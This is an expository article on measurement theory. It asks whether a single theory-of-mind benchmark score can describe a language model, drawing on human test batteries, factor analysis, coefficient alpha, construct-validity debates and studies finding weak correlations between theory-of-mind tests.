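# Can one theory-of-mind score describe an AI model? Evidence from human test batteries and language-model benchmarks

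## Theory-of-mind tests and the scores reported from them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge, intentions or emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Psychologists study it in children, healthy adults and people with psychiatric or neurological conditions, mostly by showing them short stories, pictures or films and then asking questions. In the 2020s AI researchers began to put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to compile the questions into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks give a model a single theory-of-mind score, such as 70 out of 100, which raises the question of what we can infer about the model from that score.

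The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported an early figure of this kind after giving 11 language models two closely related types of task about mistaken beliefs. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still report single scores like this one. Other researchers have since used a wider range of material, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

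A battery is a set of different tests given to the same people or models. Each test in the battery is called a sub-test and has its own score. A total score is the sum or average of the sub-test scores, while a profile lists them separately.

### What the term covers

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has one if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor with a problem, such as being locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater. They then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution (a key, for example). They listed many states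 that humans infer, including purpose, knowledge, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. No single task tests for all of these, and psychologists have grouped them in several ways.

Psychologists distinguish cognitive mental states (beliefs, knowledge and intentions) from affective ones (emotions). *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019), a review of the measures that clinicians use most, sorts dozens of tests by whether they cover cognitive states, affective states or both.

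Theory-of-mind questions also differ in how many layers of mental states they involve. A first-order question asks what someone thinks about the world, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. A second-order question asks what someone thinks that someone else thinks. "Higher-order" covers the second order and above, and Hu and colleagues report that researchers have tested language models on sixth-order inferences.

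The last division is between explicit and spontaneous reasoning. In an explicit test, the experimenter asks what a character thinks. In a spontaneous test, the experimenter doesn't mention minds and observes whether the person brings them up, or where the person looks. The two kinds of test can give different results. Eddy describes studies in which children looked longer at the correct hiding place from about age three, though children usually give the correct answer aloud only from about four.

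For AI models, it is also unclear what it would mean to "have" the ability. Hu and colleagues distinguish a model that gives the same answers as people from one that reaches those answers by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a program could look up the right product in a table without carrying out the steps a person would. A benchmark score is based only on a model's answers, so any claim about the computation behind them needs a separate argument.

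### The tests

The best-known tests are about false belief. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) describes the Sally-Anne task, in which a child watches two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, which most typically developing children over four give. Younger children tend to name the box, where they know the marble is. Experimenters often add a control question about where the object really is, to check whether the child has followed the story.

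One variant tests beliefs about the contents of a container instead of the location of an object. *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* used a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, that held pencils. After the child had seen the pencils, the experimenter closed the lid and asked what the child had first thought was inside, and then what the child's mother, who had not looked, would think was inside. The correct answer to both questions is "sweets". For a language model, the same puzzle becomes a short text, perhaps about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate".

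*Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years* scored each child's theory of mind from 0 to 2, with one point for passing the Sally-Anne task and one for passing the Smarties task. A child with a score of 1 might have passed either task.

Higher-order belief tests use longer stories. In a classic example, John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then separate. Each later hears that the truck has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The child is asked where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is the park. To give it, the child must distinguish where the truck is, where Mary believes it is (the church, correctly) and where John believes she believes it is. Children typically manage this between the ages of five and seven. Blackburn and colleagues describe two explanations for the delay. One is that children must first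 acquire a new concept, that people can have beliefs about beliefs. The other is that they already have the concept, and the longer story only puts more load on memory and language. If the second explanation is right, a higher-order item partly tests how much a person can hold in mind.

Francesca Happé wrote the Strange Stories for autistic people who might pass simpler tests by using some compensating strategy. The original set has 24 test stories, in which characters lie, joke, persuade, forget or speak sarcastically, and 6 control stories about physical events. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* reproduces one about a double bluff. An army captures an enemy soldier and wants to know whether his side's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are sure he will lie. He truthfully tells them the tanks are in the mountains.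 The experimenter asks why he said this, and a good answer explains that he expects them to disbelieve him and search the coast. Some researchers give one point for a correct answer, while others grade each answer from 0 to 2 by how fully it refers to the character's thoughts and feelings.

A faux pas test requires reasoning about belief and emotion together. In Eddy's example, Kim has made an apple pie for her uncle Tom. As she carries it out to him, he says he loves pies, except apple ones. The experimenter first asks the person being tested whether anyone said something awkward. If the person says yes, the experimenter asks who said it, why it was awkward, why he said it, and finally whether Uncle Tom knew what kind of pie it was. To get full marks, the person must recognize both that Tom did not know and that Kim would mind. The test has ten such stories and ten control stories without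 a faux pas, so a person who reports one in every story loses points.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, or Eyes test, uses photographs rather than stories. The revised version, which Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues published in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* (2001), has 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words to choose from. For one of them the choices are serious, ashamed, alarmed and bewildered, and the correct answer is "serious". The correct answers were set by agreement, because there is no independent way to establish what a face in a photograph expresses. At least five of eight judges had to favour the intended word, and then at least half of a sample of 225 adults had to pick it, with no more than a quarter choosing any one of the wrong words. Four of the 40 candidate items failed that second check. Someone guessing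 at random would average 9 out of 36, and 13 is the lowest score significantly better than chance. Baron-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the test involves only part of theory of mind, because a person can recognise compassion in a pair of eyes without working out what the compassion is about. A person also has to know the words, so the test comes with a glossary.

In the animated triangles task, viewers watch twelve clips of a large red triangle and a small blue one moving around a screen. Most clips last a little over half a minute. In four the triangles drift at random, in four they interact physically, for example by chasing, and in four one seems to influence the other's mind, for example by coaxing it out of an enclosure. In the usual version, viewers describe each clip freely and the experimenter avoids any hint that minds are involved, so the task tests whether viewers attribute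 mental states spontaneously. Trained raters then score the descriptions. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* used a total score out of 32 across the four "mental" clips: up to 8 points for how well the description fitted, up to 20 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and up to 4 for mentioning mental states. Intention therefore accounts for five eighths of the available points. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* examined a version in which adolescents sorted each clip into no interaction, physical interaction or mental interaction. This version is much easier to mark, but viewers can learn from the third option that minds may be involved.

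The Director Task tests reasoning about what another person can see and does not involve anyone's feelings. It draws on studies of conversation such as *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, which tracked people's eye movements as they followed instructions to move objects, some of them hidden from the speaker. In the version described in *Impaired Self-Other Distinction and Subcortical Gray-Matter Alterations Characterize Socio-Cognitive Disturbances*, the participant faces a grid of 16 boxes, eight of which contain objects. The "Director" sits on the far side, where opaque backs hide the contents of five boxes from her. She tells the participant to move the smallest apple one box down. The smallest apple is in a box she cannot see into, so the participant must ignore it and move the medium-sized one. The researchers record both accuracy and speed.

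### Correlations and factors

Whether it makes sense to add up scores from such different tests depends partly on how the scores correlate. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how far two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same test takers. At 1, the scores fit a rising straight line exactly. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict a person's score on one test from their score on the other. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Baron-Cohen and colleagues found a correlation of .09 between the Eyes test and IQ, which they treated as no correlation, and −.53 between the Eyes test and a questionnaire on autistic traits.

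Scores from the general-population adults in the same study can illustrate the difference between correlations of .1 and .7. These adults averaged 26.2 on the Eyes test, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores around the average) of 3.6. Suppose one of them scores 29.8, one standard deviation above average, and then takes a second test with the same average and spread. If the two tests correlate at .1, the best guess for the second score is about 26.6, close to the 26.2 we would guess without knowing the first score. If they correlate at .7, the best guess is about 28.7. The difference also shows in how many people score in the top half on both tests. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is .1, about 53 of every 100 people in the top half on the first test would also be in the top half on the second, compared with 50 by chance. At .7, about 75 would be, and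 the other 25 would fall in the bottom half.

The correlation between two sub-tests does not show whether one is harder than the other. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on faux pas than on false belief, the two sub-tests would still correlate perfectly. A correlation also has to be calculated across a group of test takers. One model that takes two tests once provides only a single pair of scores, so a researcher needs a model panel, meaning a set of models whose scores can be compared.

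A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from a table of correlations. Six sub-tests, for example, give 15 correlations, one for each pair. If all 15 are about .5, they could be explained by one factor that differs between test takers and raises or lowers all six scores together. If instead three belief tests correlate at .6 with one another, three emotion tests do the same, and any belief test correlates with any emotion test at only .05, one factor no longer fits, but two do. Real tables are seldom this tidy, so researchers use a family of methods called factor analysis to estimate how many factors a table needs. The first factor is called dominant when it accounts for far more of the shared variation than any other.

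The arithmetic does not show what the factor measures. If all six sub-tests were long written stories, differences in reading skill could produce the first pattern just as well as differences in theory of mind could.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has four sub-tests, each scored out of 100 and weighted equally, and two invented models take it.

| Sub-test | Model A | Model B |
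|---|---|---|
| False belief | 96 | 58 |
| Second-order belief | 88 | 46 |
| Strange Stories | 56 | 84 |
| Faux pas | 40 | 92 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

Two models with different strengths can tie on a leaderboard that shows only average scores. Model A might nearly always be right about who knows what, and about what one person thinks another knows, but miss most of the remarks that would hurt someone. Model B might catch those remarks but do badly on the belief tasks. A company that wanted an assistant to track which colleagues had seen which draft of a contract would have reason to try A first, but it would probably start with B for answering letters from bereaved customers.

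## What a single score assumes about the thing measured

Models A and B both average 70, but any four percentages can be averaged. Calling that average a measure of theory of mind adds a claim about why the four scores came out as they did. Psychologists have a standard way of stating this claim, which yields predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

### The one-factor model

The claim is that a single ability contributes to every sub-test. In the one-factor model, a test taker's score on a sub-test is a sum of three terms:

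score = (loading × factor) + specific part + error

The factor is the test taker's level of the common ability, and the same value goes into the equation for every sub-test. Each sub-test has its own loading, which is how much the expected score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The specific part covers anything else the sub-test consistently requires, such as knowing the word "bewildered" in the Eyes test. Error is luck, which for a language model includes the randomness in how it picks its words. We cannot separate the specific part from error with only one sitting of a test.

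If researchers rescale the scores and the factor to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts and errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two sub-tests is the product of their loadings. If false belief loads at .9, second-order belief at .8, the Strange Stories at .6 and faux pas at .5, the two belief tests correlate at .72, while the Strange Stories and faux pas correlate at .30. The factor has to account for all of the correlation between sub-tests. Among test takers with the same level of the factor, those who do well on false belief should be no more likely than the rest to do well on faux pas. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) call this principle local independence and trace it to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence.

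Four loadings produce six correlations here, which limits the values the correlations can take. The correlation between the two belief tests times the correlation between the other two sub-tests is .72 × .30 = .216. The two other ways of pairing the four sub-tests give the same product (.54 × .40 and .45 × .48). If these products differ in real data by more than chance would explain, the one-factor model is wrong. With three sub-tests there are as many loadings as correlations, so almost any three positive correlations will fit, and with two there is nothing to check. A benchmark made of two or three sub-tests therefore cannot test the one-factor model.

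A good fit doesn't prove that the factor exists, either. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The tosses perfectly fit the Rasch model, a relative of the one-factor model for questions marked right or wrong.

### Reflective scores and formative indices

A reflective score is a total that a researcher justifies by saying that one underlying attribute causes all the sub-test results. A formative index is a total that its makers define by choosing parts and weights, without claiming that one attribute causes those parts. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the difference with dominance and socioeconomic status. Dominance makes a person more likely to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". Researchers build socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so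 a pay rise increases a person's status on the index rather than resulting from it.

Weak correlations between sub-tests are evidence against a reflective theory-of-mind total, because a strong common cause would have made the sub-tests rise and fall together. They are compatible with a formative index, which doesn't require its parts to correlate. A researcher could combine income and neighbourhood in an index even in a country where the two were unrelated. Weak correlations are even a reason to include several sub-tests in an index, because a sub-test that correlated perfectly with another would add no information.

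Low correlations between sub-tests do not by themselves rule out a reflective score. If five sub-tests all correlate at .10, the one-factor model fits exactly, with every loading at .32. But the factor then accounts for only 10% of the variance in each sub-test, which contradicts the stronger claim that a benchmark's headline score usually needs, that the common ability is the main influence on each result. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, accepted that even low correlations could support the idea of a general trait, provided they were consistent. A noisy test also correlates weakly with other tests of the same ability, so researchers have to estimate the noise before they conclude that the theory is wrong.

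A formative index requires someone to choose weights, and that choice can determine which model scores higher. Models A and B tie at 70 when all four sub-tests count equally. If the two belief tests count for 30% each and the other two for 20% each, Model A scores 74.4 and Model B 66.4. Two benchmarks with different sub-tests also define different formative indices, even if both are called "theory of mind", whereas two reflective scores from different sub-tests could measure the same quantity.

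An index also cannot explain its own parts. Low socioeconomic status does not cause a low income, and a low theory-of-mind index would not explain why Model B fails second-order belief tasks. The better defence of an index is that it can help predict outcomes. As Borsboom and colleagues point out, researchers can test whether socioeconomic status acts as a single variable in predicting health. Benchmark makers could likewise check whether their total predicts some outcome as well as the sub-scores do.

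Data often can't show whether a total score reflects a common cause of its parts or is a composite formed from them. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, analysed 278 students' scores on the Eyes test, on a questionnaire about socially awkward incidents in short stories, and on the English, reading and mathematics sections of the ACT, a US college admissions test. They used the ACT sections to represent general intelligence and modelled it twice, once as a common cause of the three section scores and once as a formative composite of them. Both models fitted well, and the estimated effect of intelligence on theory of mind was .57 in the first and .56 in the second.

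The two versions differed in what "intelligence" contained. In the formative version, mathematics contributed next to nothing, so the composite was almost entirely verbal. Navarro and colleagues concluded that comparing the fit of the two models could not settle the choice between them, because they are based on different views of what intelligence is. The makers of a theory-of-mind total likewise have to say which kind of score they mean and supply the evidence that kind requires.

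### Coefficient alpha

Researchers often support a total by reporting coefficient alpha, also known as Cronbach's alpha, which usually runs from 0 to 1. It estimates the reliability of the total, meaning how far the total would put the same test takers in the same order again. If there are *k* sub-tests and every pair correlates at *r*, then (with scores rescaled as before)

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

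A different figure describes how much the sub-tests have in common: the percentage of their total variance that one weighted combination of them can account for. After rescaling, each sub-test has a variance of 1, so the total for *k* sub-tests is *k*. The most that one combination can account for is the first eigenvalue, which equals 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* when every pair of sub-tests has the same correlation *r*. Dividing the eigenvalue by *k* gives the percentage.

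| Sub-tests | Correlation between each pair | First eigenvalue | Share of variance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .10 | 1.4 | 28% | .36 |
| 5 | .70 | 3.8 | 76% | .92 |
| 30 | .10 | 3.9 | 13% | .77 |
| 30 | .70 | 21.3 | 71% | .99 |

The first factor would account for 20% of the variance even if the five sub-tests were completely unrelated, so the 28% at a correlation of .10 is only 8 points above that baseline. The 76% at .70 indicates a dominant factor.

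With thirty sub-tests correlated at .10, alpha is .77, which is above the .70 that many researchers treat as acceptable. Alpha is higher because there are more sub-tests, although they have no more in common than the five that produced an alpha of .36. When researchers add up many scores, the parts specific to each sub-test and the errors tend to cancel, while the common part accumulates. An alpha of .77 suggests that the total is fairly stable, but the common factor still explains only 10% of the variance in each sub-test.

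That example had at least one weak factor, but alpha can also be high when there are two factors. For the three belief tests and three emotion tests in the earlier invented example (correlations of .6 within each group and .05 between them), alpha is .69. Doubling the battery to six tests of each kind, with the same correlations, raises alpha to .84. The first two eigenvalues are then 4.3 and 3.7, or 36% and 31% of the variance, so neither factor is dominant. A researcher who saw only the alpha of .84 could easily conclude that the battery measures one ability well, when it measures two that are almost unrelated.

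Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, made such calculations for hypothetical tests that varied in length, average correlation and number of unrelated dimensions. In the simulations described in *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion*, most alphas were above .80, however weakly the dimensions were related. Researchers still publish work that mistakes a high alpha for evidence of a single dimension. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that reported alphas of .92, .90 and .92 for three surveys as an indication that its questionnaire was "measuring one construct". Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend alpha as a useful lower bound on the reliability of a total score. But a lower bound on reliability doesn't show how many factors a test measures, and a researcher who wants to count them has to look at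 the whole table of correlations.

### Factors depend on who takes the test

Correlations exist only where test takers differ. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrate this with heritability, the share of the differences in a trait that is due to genetic differences. If an epidemic left a single survivor, height would no longer have a heritability, although the survivor would be as tall as before. Similarly, if every AI model on a panel got identical scores, there would be no correlations and no factor, whatever the models could do.

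The choice of panel can therefore create a factor or remove one. Suppose half the models on a panel are old and half are new, and the sub-tests are uncorrelated within each half. On every sub-test, the new models score higher on average by two within-half standard deviations. Every pair of sub-tests then correlates at .5 across the whole panel, and the one-factor model fits perfectly. If the panel includes only the new models, the sub-tests are uncorrelated and there is no common factor.

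The example is an instance of a general result that Borsboom and colleagues take from the statistical literature. Researchers cannot use averages, variances and correlations alone to distinguish a set of factors from a set of types with one more member. The five factors of personality research, for instance, could equally be six types of person. One factor could likewise be two types, so a one-factor result on a model panel might reflect either an ability that varies by degree or two kinds of model.

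People differ in age, schooling and health, among other things, while language models differ in size and in how their developers trained them. These two sets of differences need not produce the same correlations between test scores. A battery could show several weakly related factors in human adults and one strong factor across AI models, or the reverse. The human result is a reason to check the factor structure across AI models, but that check requires data from the models themselves.

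We can also infer very little about what happens inside one mind from factors found in a population. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues describe how the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues simulated people whose scores varied over time. Each person's scores had a different structure, with between one and four factors. When the researchers analysed the differences between these people in the usual way, one factor was enough to fit the data. In another simulation, Molenaar compared each person's factor scores from the population model with those from that person's own model. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

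This can happen because comparisons between people depend heavily on each person's average level, whereas comparisons within a person depend on movements around that average. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues give an imaginary example in which coffee makes every individual more neurotic, but the people who drink most of it are calmer than average to begin with. The correlation between coffee and neuroticism would then be positive within each person and negative across the population. The inference also fails in the other direction, because differences in people's averages could produce almost any structure between them, even if a single factor governed every individual's changes over time.

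The structure of a population model carries over to individuals only if each person has the same measurement structure and differences in average scores come only from differences in the factor. Every feature of the model would carry over only if following one person indefinitely gave the same results as testing endlessly many people once. In that case, if 20% of people had an IQ above 115, each person would score above 115 on 20% of occasions. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues call that nonsensical. They add that researchers can't assume the weaker conditions for the structure to carry over either, and have to test them case by case.

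The 2003 paper makes the same argument using the example of Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, holds it in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is a variable that describes how Einstein differs from other people, and is not one of the steps he goes through to reach the answer.

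Weinberger disagrees, arguing that if such a variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each subject. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom responds to this criticism and credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. The disagreement matters less for interpreting a factor analysis than it may seem. Even if Weinberger is right about what a cause has to be, an analysis of differences between people does not show that the factor is a cause.

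Evidence about one AI model has to come from that model, for example from changing the questions in controlled ways and seeing which answers change together. If belief tests and emotion tests fell on separate factors in a human study, that would not show that a person has a separate mechanism for each, let alone that an AI model does. And if AI models' scores all fell on one factor, that would not show that a single mechanism inside each model produces its answers.

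### Three accounts of construct validity

Even if a total score has a dominant factor and a high alpha in the relevant population, researchers have to show that it measures theory of mind and not, say, reading comprehension. Three influential accounts of construct validity require different evidence for this.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a psychological term gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of these laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect unobservable attributes to each other, and others connect those attributes to observations. A network for theory of mind might include the claims that scores rise in early childhood and that false-belief and faux pas scores correlate more with each other than with vocabulary. On this account, anyone who creates a total score has to publish the network behind it and check the network's predictions.

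In Navarro and colleagues' student data, the two theory-of-mind tests correlated with each other at .35. That is only slightly higher than each test's correlation with ACT English, which was .33 for the awkward-incidents questionnaire and .30 for the Eyes test. If theory of mind were separate from verbal ability, we would expect a larger gap.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the attribute, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. They imagine an investigator who builds an intelligence test from seven sub-tests, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Four correlate with one another, and the other three correlate with none of the others. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but has to reconsider when a wordless puzzle with mimed instructions correlates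 strongly with the four. The makers of a theory-of-mind battery could similarly respond to weak correlations by dropping sub-tests or splitting the concept, but Cronbach and Meehl insist on fresh data for the new version. They also warn that high internal consistency may lower validity. If the theory divides an ability into distinct parts, sub-tests that all correlate strongly are probably missing some of them.

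Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted the question of validity from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. Freiesleben (2026) calls this the inferential account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On this view, each interpretation and use of a score needs support, which for Messick includes considering the ethical consequences of using it. The company that wants an assistant to answer letters from bereaved customers would need evidence that a model's total holds up on new questions, that short stories resemble such letters closely enough, and that the total is a better guide than the faux pas score alone. It would also have to consider how a tactless reply affects a customer. The total could be invalid for this use even if it is valid for comparing research prototypes.

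In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue for a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers, instead of collecting correlations with other tests. This is the most demanding standard for a theory-of-mind total, because it requires a single real attribute behind all the sub-tests. If the sub-tests reflect several attributes, each might be a valid measure of its own attribute, but the total would not be a valid measure of anything. A formative index could never be valid in this sense, although it could still be useful.

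### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, asks which of these accounts suits language models and chooses Cronbach and Meehl's, partly by ruling out the others. The causal account would require researchers to show that a language model possesses theory of mind as an internal attribute, and he thinks it is unclear what that would mean. Defenders of this account could appeal to interpretability research, which looks for the components inside a neural network that produce particular behaviours, but Freiesleben replies that it has mostly explained narrow things, such as how models handle addition or facts about Paris. They could also reserve words like "reasoning" for humans, but he considers that too restrictive because the words help people describe and predict what models do. He objects that the inferential account offers little help in saying what the construct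 is, and notes that Kane himself turns to nomological networks for theoretical constructs.

He then proposes that researchers specify a network, build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, check whether scores across models correlate as the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. To illustrate this with reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. In his example, the reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores, and it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

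The procedure has two advantages. It requires benchmark makers to commit themselves before they see the data, and, as Freiesleben points out, giving a language model another test is far easier than recalling human volunteers. But it has three problems when applied to a total theory-of-mind score.

The first problem is choosing a network. Most specialists in human abilities accept a mature theory of reasoning, but theory of mind has several competing schemes. Hu and colleagues mention one that lists separate abilities, another built around a set of experimental tasks, and a proposal to classify tests by the sources of information they require. A benchmark's makers could choose whichever scheme suited their results.

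Freiesleben's correlation checks also mostly do not test whether a capability's parts belong together. He compares different benchmarks for the same task, and one capability's total with another's, but he does not require the different tasks within a capability to correlate. A theory-of-mind average could therefore pass if it correlated as expected with other capabilities' totals, even if its own sub-tests correlated at only .10. Cronbach and Meehl counted correlations among a test's parts as evidence, so his framework could easily bring this check back from theirs.

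The most serious problem arises when the data don't fit the network. Freiesleben admits that either the benchmark or the theory could be at fault, and recommends that researchers often doubt the benchmark first. That is sensible because benchmarks are frequently poor, but the network describes humans. If researchers keep blaming the benchmark whenever AI models fail to show the human pattern, they will never find out whether AI models have a different one. For example, if emotional intelligence and reasoning scores correlate strongly across a panel of models, the emotion benchmark may be testing reasoning by accident, or the two abilities may really go together in AI models. Researchers can tell which explanation is right only with further evidence about the benchmark itself.

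Freiesleben acknowledges that borrowing a human network is contestable and that the network for AI models may turn out to be different. He starts with the human one because people interpret "reasoning" or "morality" as they would if the speaker meant a person. This is a good reason to check whether AI models show the human pattern, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. The human network is still useful as a record of what the audience will assume. Someone who hears that a model has good theory of mind will assume that it can probably handle both a false-belief puzzle and a hurtful remark. If the two abilities do not go together in AI models, the term will mislead that listener, and a benchmark's makers ought to know this before they use it.

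Freiesleben's account also doesn't support every claim that a reflective score would. Borsboom and colleagues argue that people can be wrong about someone's position on a factor only if that person has a true position on it. A laboratory that describes a score of 70 as an estimate of a model's theory of mind, with a margin of error for the ability itself, therefore makes the causal commitment that Freiesleben wanted to avoid. It can avoid that dispute by presenting the total as a formative index and testing what the index predicts.

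### Matching answers and matching computation

How much of the human evidence applies to AI models also depends on what it means to say that a model "has" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe a third meaning, stronger than matching people's answers or matching their computation. In this meaning, the computation is also theory-like, in that the model has an internal account of how mental states lead to actions and uses it in reverse to infer mental states from actions.

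The mirror test illustrates the gap between an answer and the computation that produces it. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks into a mirror, and touching the forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself. Its success also wouldn't imply that children pass the test in the same way.

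Hu and colleagues think the distinction explains much of the disagreement over language models, because most of the favourable studies compare answers, while most of the unfavourable ones alter the questions to find out how a model reaches its answers. They want evaluation to focus on computation. They argue that listing every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible is like listing every multiplication problem. They prefer benchmarks that change the situation but keep the principle. In one benchmark they recommend, a system might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the character goes through a hole in a barrier.

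If researchers claim only that a model's answers match human answers, they can use the human tasks and answer key, but they can't assume that the human factor structure applies to the model. A model that gives the typical human answer to every question has matched an average, whereas the factors in human data come from how people differ from that average. Similarly, as the robot at the mirror illustrates, two tests that draw on one ability in children could depend on two unrelated tricks in a machine.

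If the computation matches too, more of the human evidence applies to the AI model, including findings about which steps a task requires. Researchers would also have reason to expect damage to a shared step to harm every task that uses it. Correlations between sub-tests across a panel of models would still depend on how the models differ. If the models all carried out the shared step equally well and differed only in vocabulary, the sub-tests would correlate because of vocabulary.

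Extra demands of that kind are hard to keep out. Hu and colleagues discuss a version of the popcorn puzzle in which the bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent. Several language models that had solved the original answered that Sam, who can see the popcorn, would believe the bag held chocolate. A model might fail because it cannot reason about beliefs, or because it does not connect "transparent" with what Sam can see. People also did worse on such altered items, though not as badly as the models. In the one-factor model, a demand that affects only one sub-test goes into that sub-test's specific part and weakens its correlations with the others. If the makers of a benchmark lengthen all the stories to make them harder, the demand affects every sub-test, and the correlations can rise for reasons unrelated to reasoning about other minds.

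## Human studies that gave several tests to the same people

If one ability strongly influences every theory-of-mind test, people who do well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Researchers can check this only by giving several tests to the same people, and they have done so less often than the tests' popularity would suggest. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies and identified 75 tests, 29 of which had no reported correlation with any of the others.

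In the available studies, adults' scores on different kinds of test tend to correlate weakly or not at all, while children's scores on tests that resemble each other tend to correlate fairly well.

### Batteries with no common factor

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave batteries of theory-of-mind tests to preschoolers, school-age children and adults. They chose varied tests because theory-of-mind tests differ in format, difficulty, emotional content and whether they explicitly ask about mental states. Scores varied widely within each age group, which left room for correlations between tests to appear, but the correlations were minimal in all three groups.

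*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) reports correlations between tests ranging from −.115 to .125 among the adults. Even at .125, scores on one test account for less than 2% of the variance in the other. A factor analysis of the adults' scores found no clear structure. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) notes that the samples of children were too small for a factor analysis, so the conclusion about children depends on the correlations alone.

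Warnell and Redcay suggest that understanding other people well may emerge from many separate skills used in the right social setting. Montgomery and colleagues object that Warnell and Redcay chose their tests for variety rather than to test a particular theory. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find out how the mind is organised, but it matters less for judging a total score, because the makers of a broad benchmark also choose their sub-tests for variety.

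Hayward and Homer (2017) gave six tests designed for older children to a sample aged 7 to 13 and found no clear common ability either. Many children had trouble following the Strange Stories, so Hayward and Homer counted only the stories that a child had understood. Scored this way, the Strange Stories correlated at .06 with second-order false belief in 107 children, as Montgomery and colleagues report. This is surprisingly low, since both tests use stories and require children to work out what a character thinks or means.

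### Pooled results for pairs of tests

One battery can easily give an unusual result, so it helps to combine samples. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) dispute the claim partly by arguing that the tests behind it don't correlate with one another. They combined 27 samples for the Strange Stories and the Eyes test and found a weighted average correlation of .089, with a 99.9% confidence interval from −.001 to .178.

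Gernsbacher and Yergeau emphasise that the interval includes zero, but it only just does, and 99.9% is an unusually strict standard. At the customary 95%, the same figures would give an interval of roughly .04 to .14, so the correlation is probably above zero, but tiny.

They also list studies in which other pairs of tests did not correlate significantly. For example, four samples of 80 to 178 people showed no significant correlation between the Strange Stories and the animated triangles, and six samples, some of only about 50 people, showed none between the Eyes test and the faux pas test. These lists are weaker evidence than the pooled average. If the true correlation were .2, a study of 50 people would find no significant correlation about seven times out of ten, so we can't tell from a run of non-significant results in small samples whether a correlation is weak or absent.

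Yeung and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They collected correlations between tests in adults without psychiatric or neurological conditions, and 63 of the 93 with a reported value were above .19. But a correlation of .19 means that two tests share less than 4% of their variance. When a study reported several correlations for the same pair of tests, Yeung and colleagues also counted only the highest. For example, one of the 63 comes from a study that compared stories told in cartoons with stories told in words, where the correlations ranged from .008 to .529. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the result the most optimistic picture.

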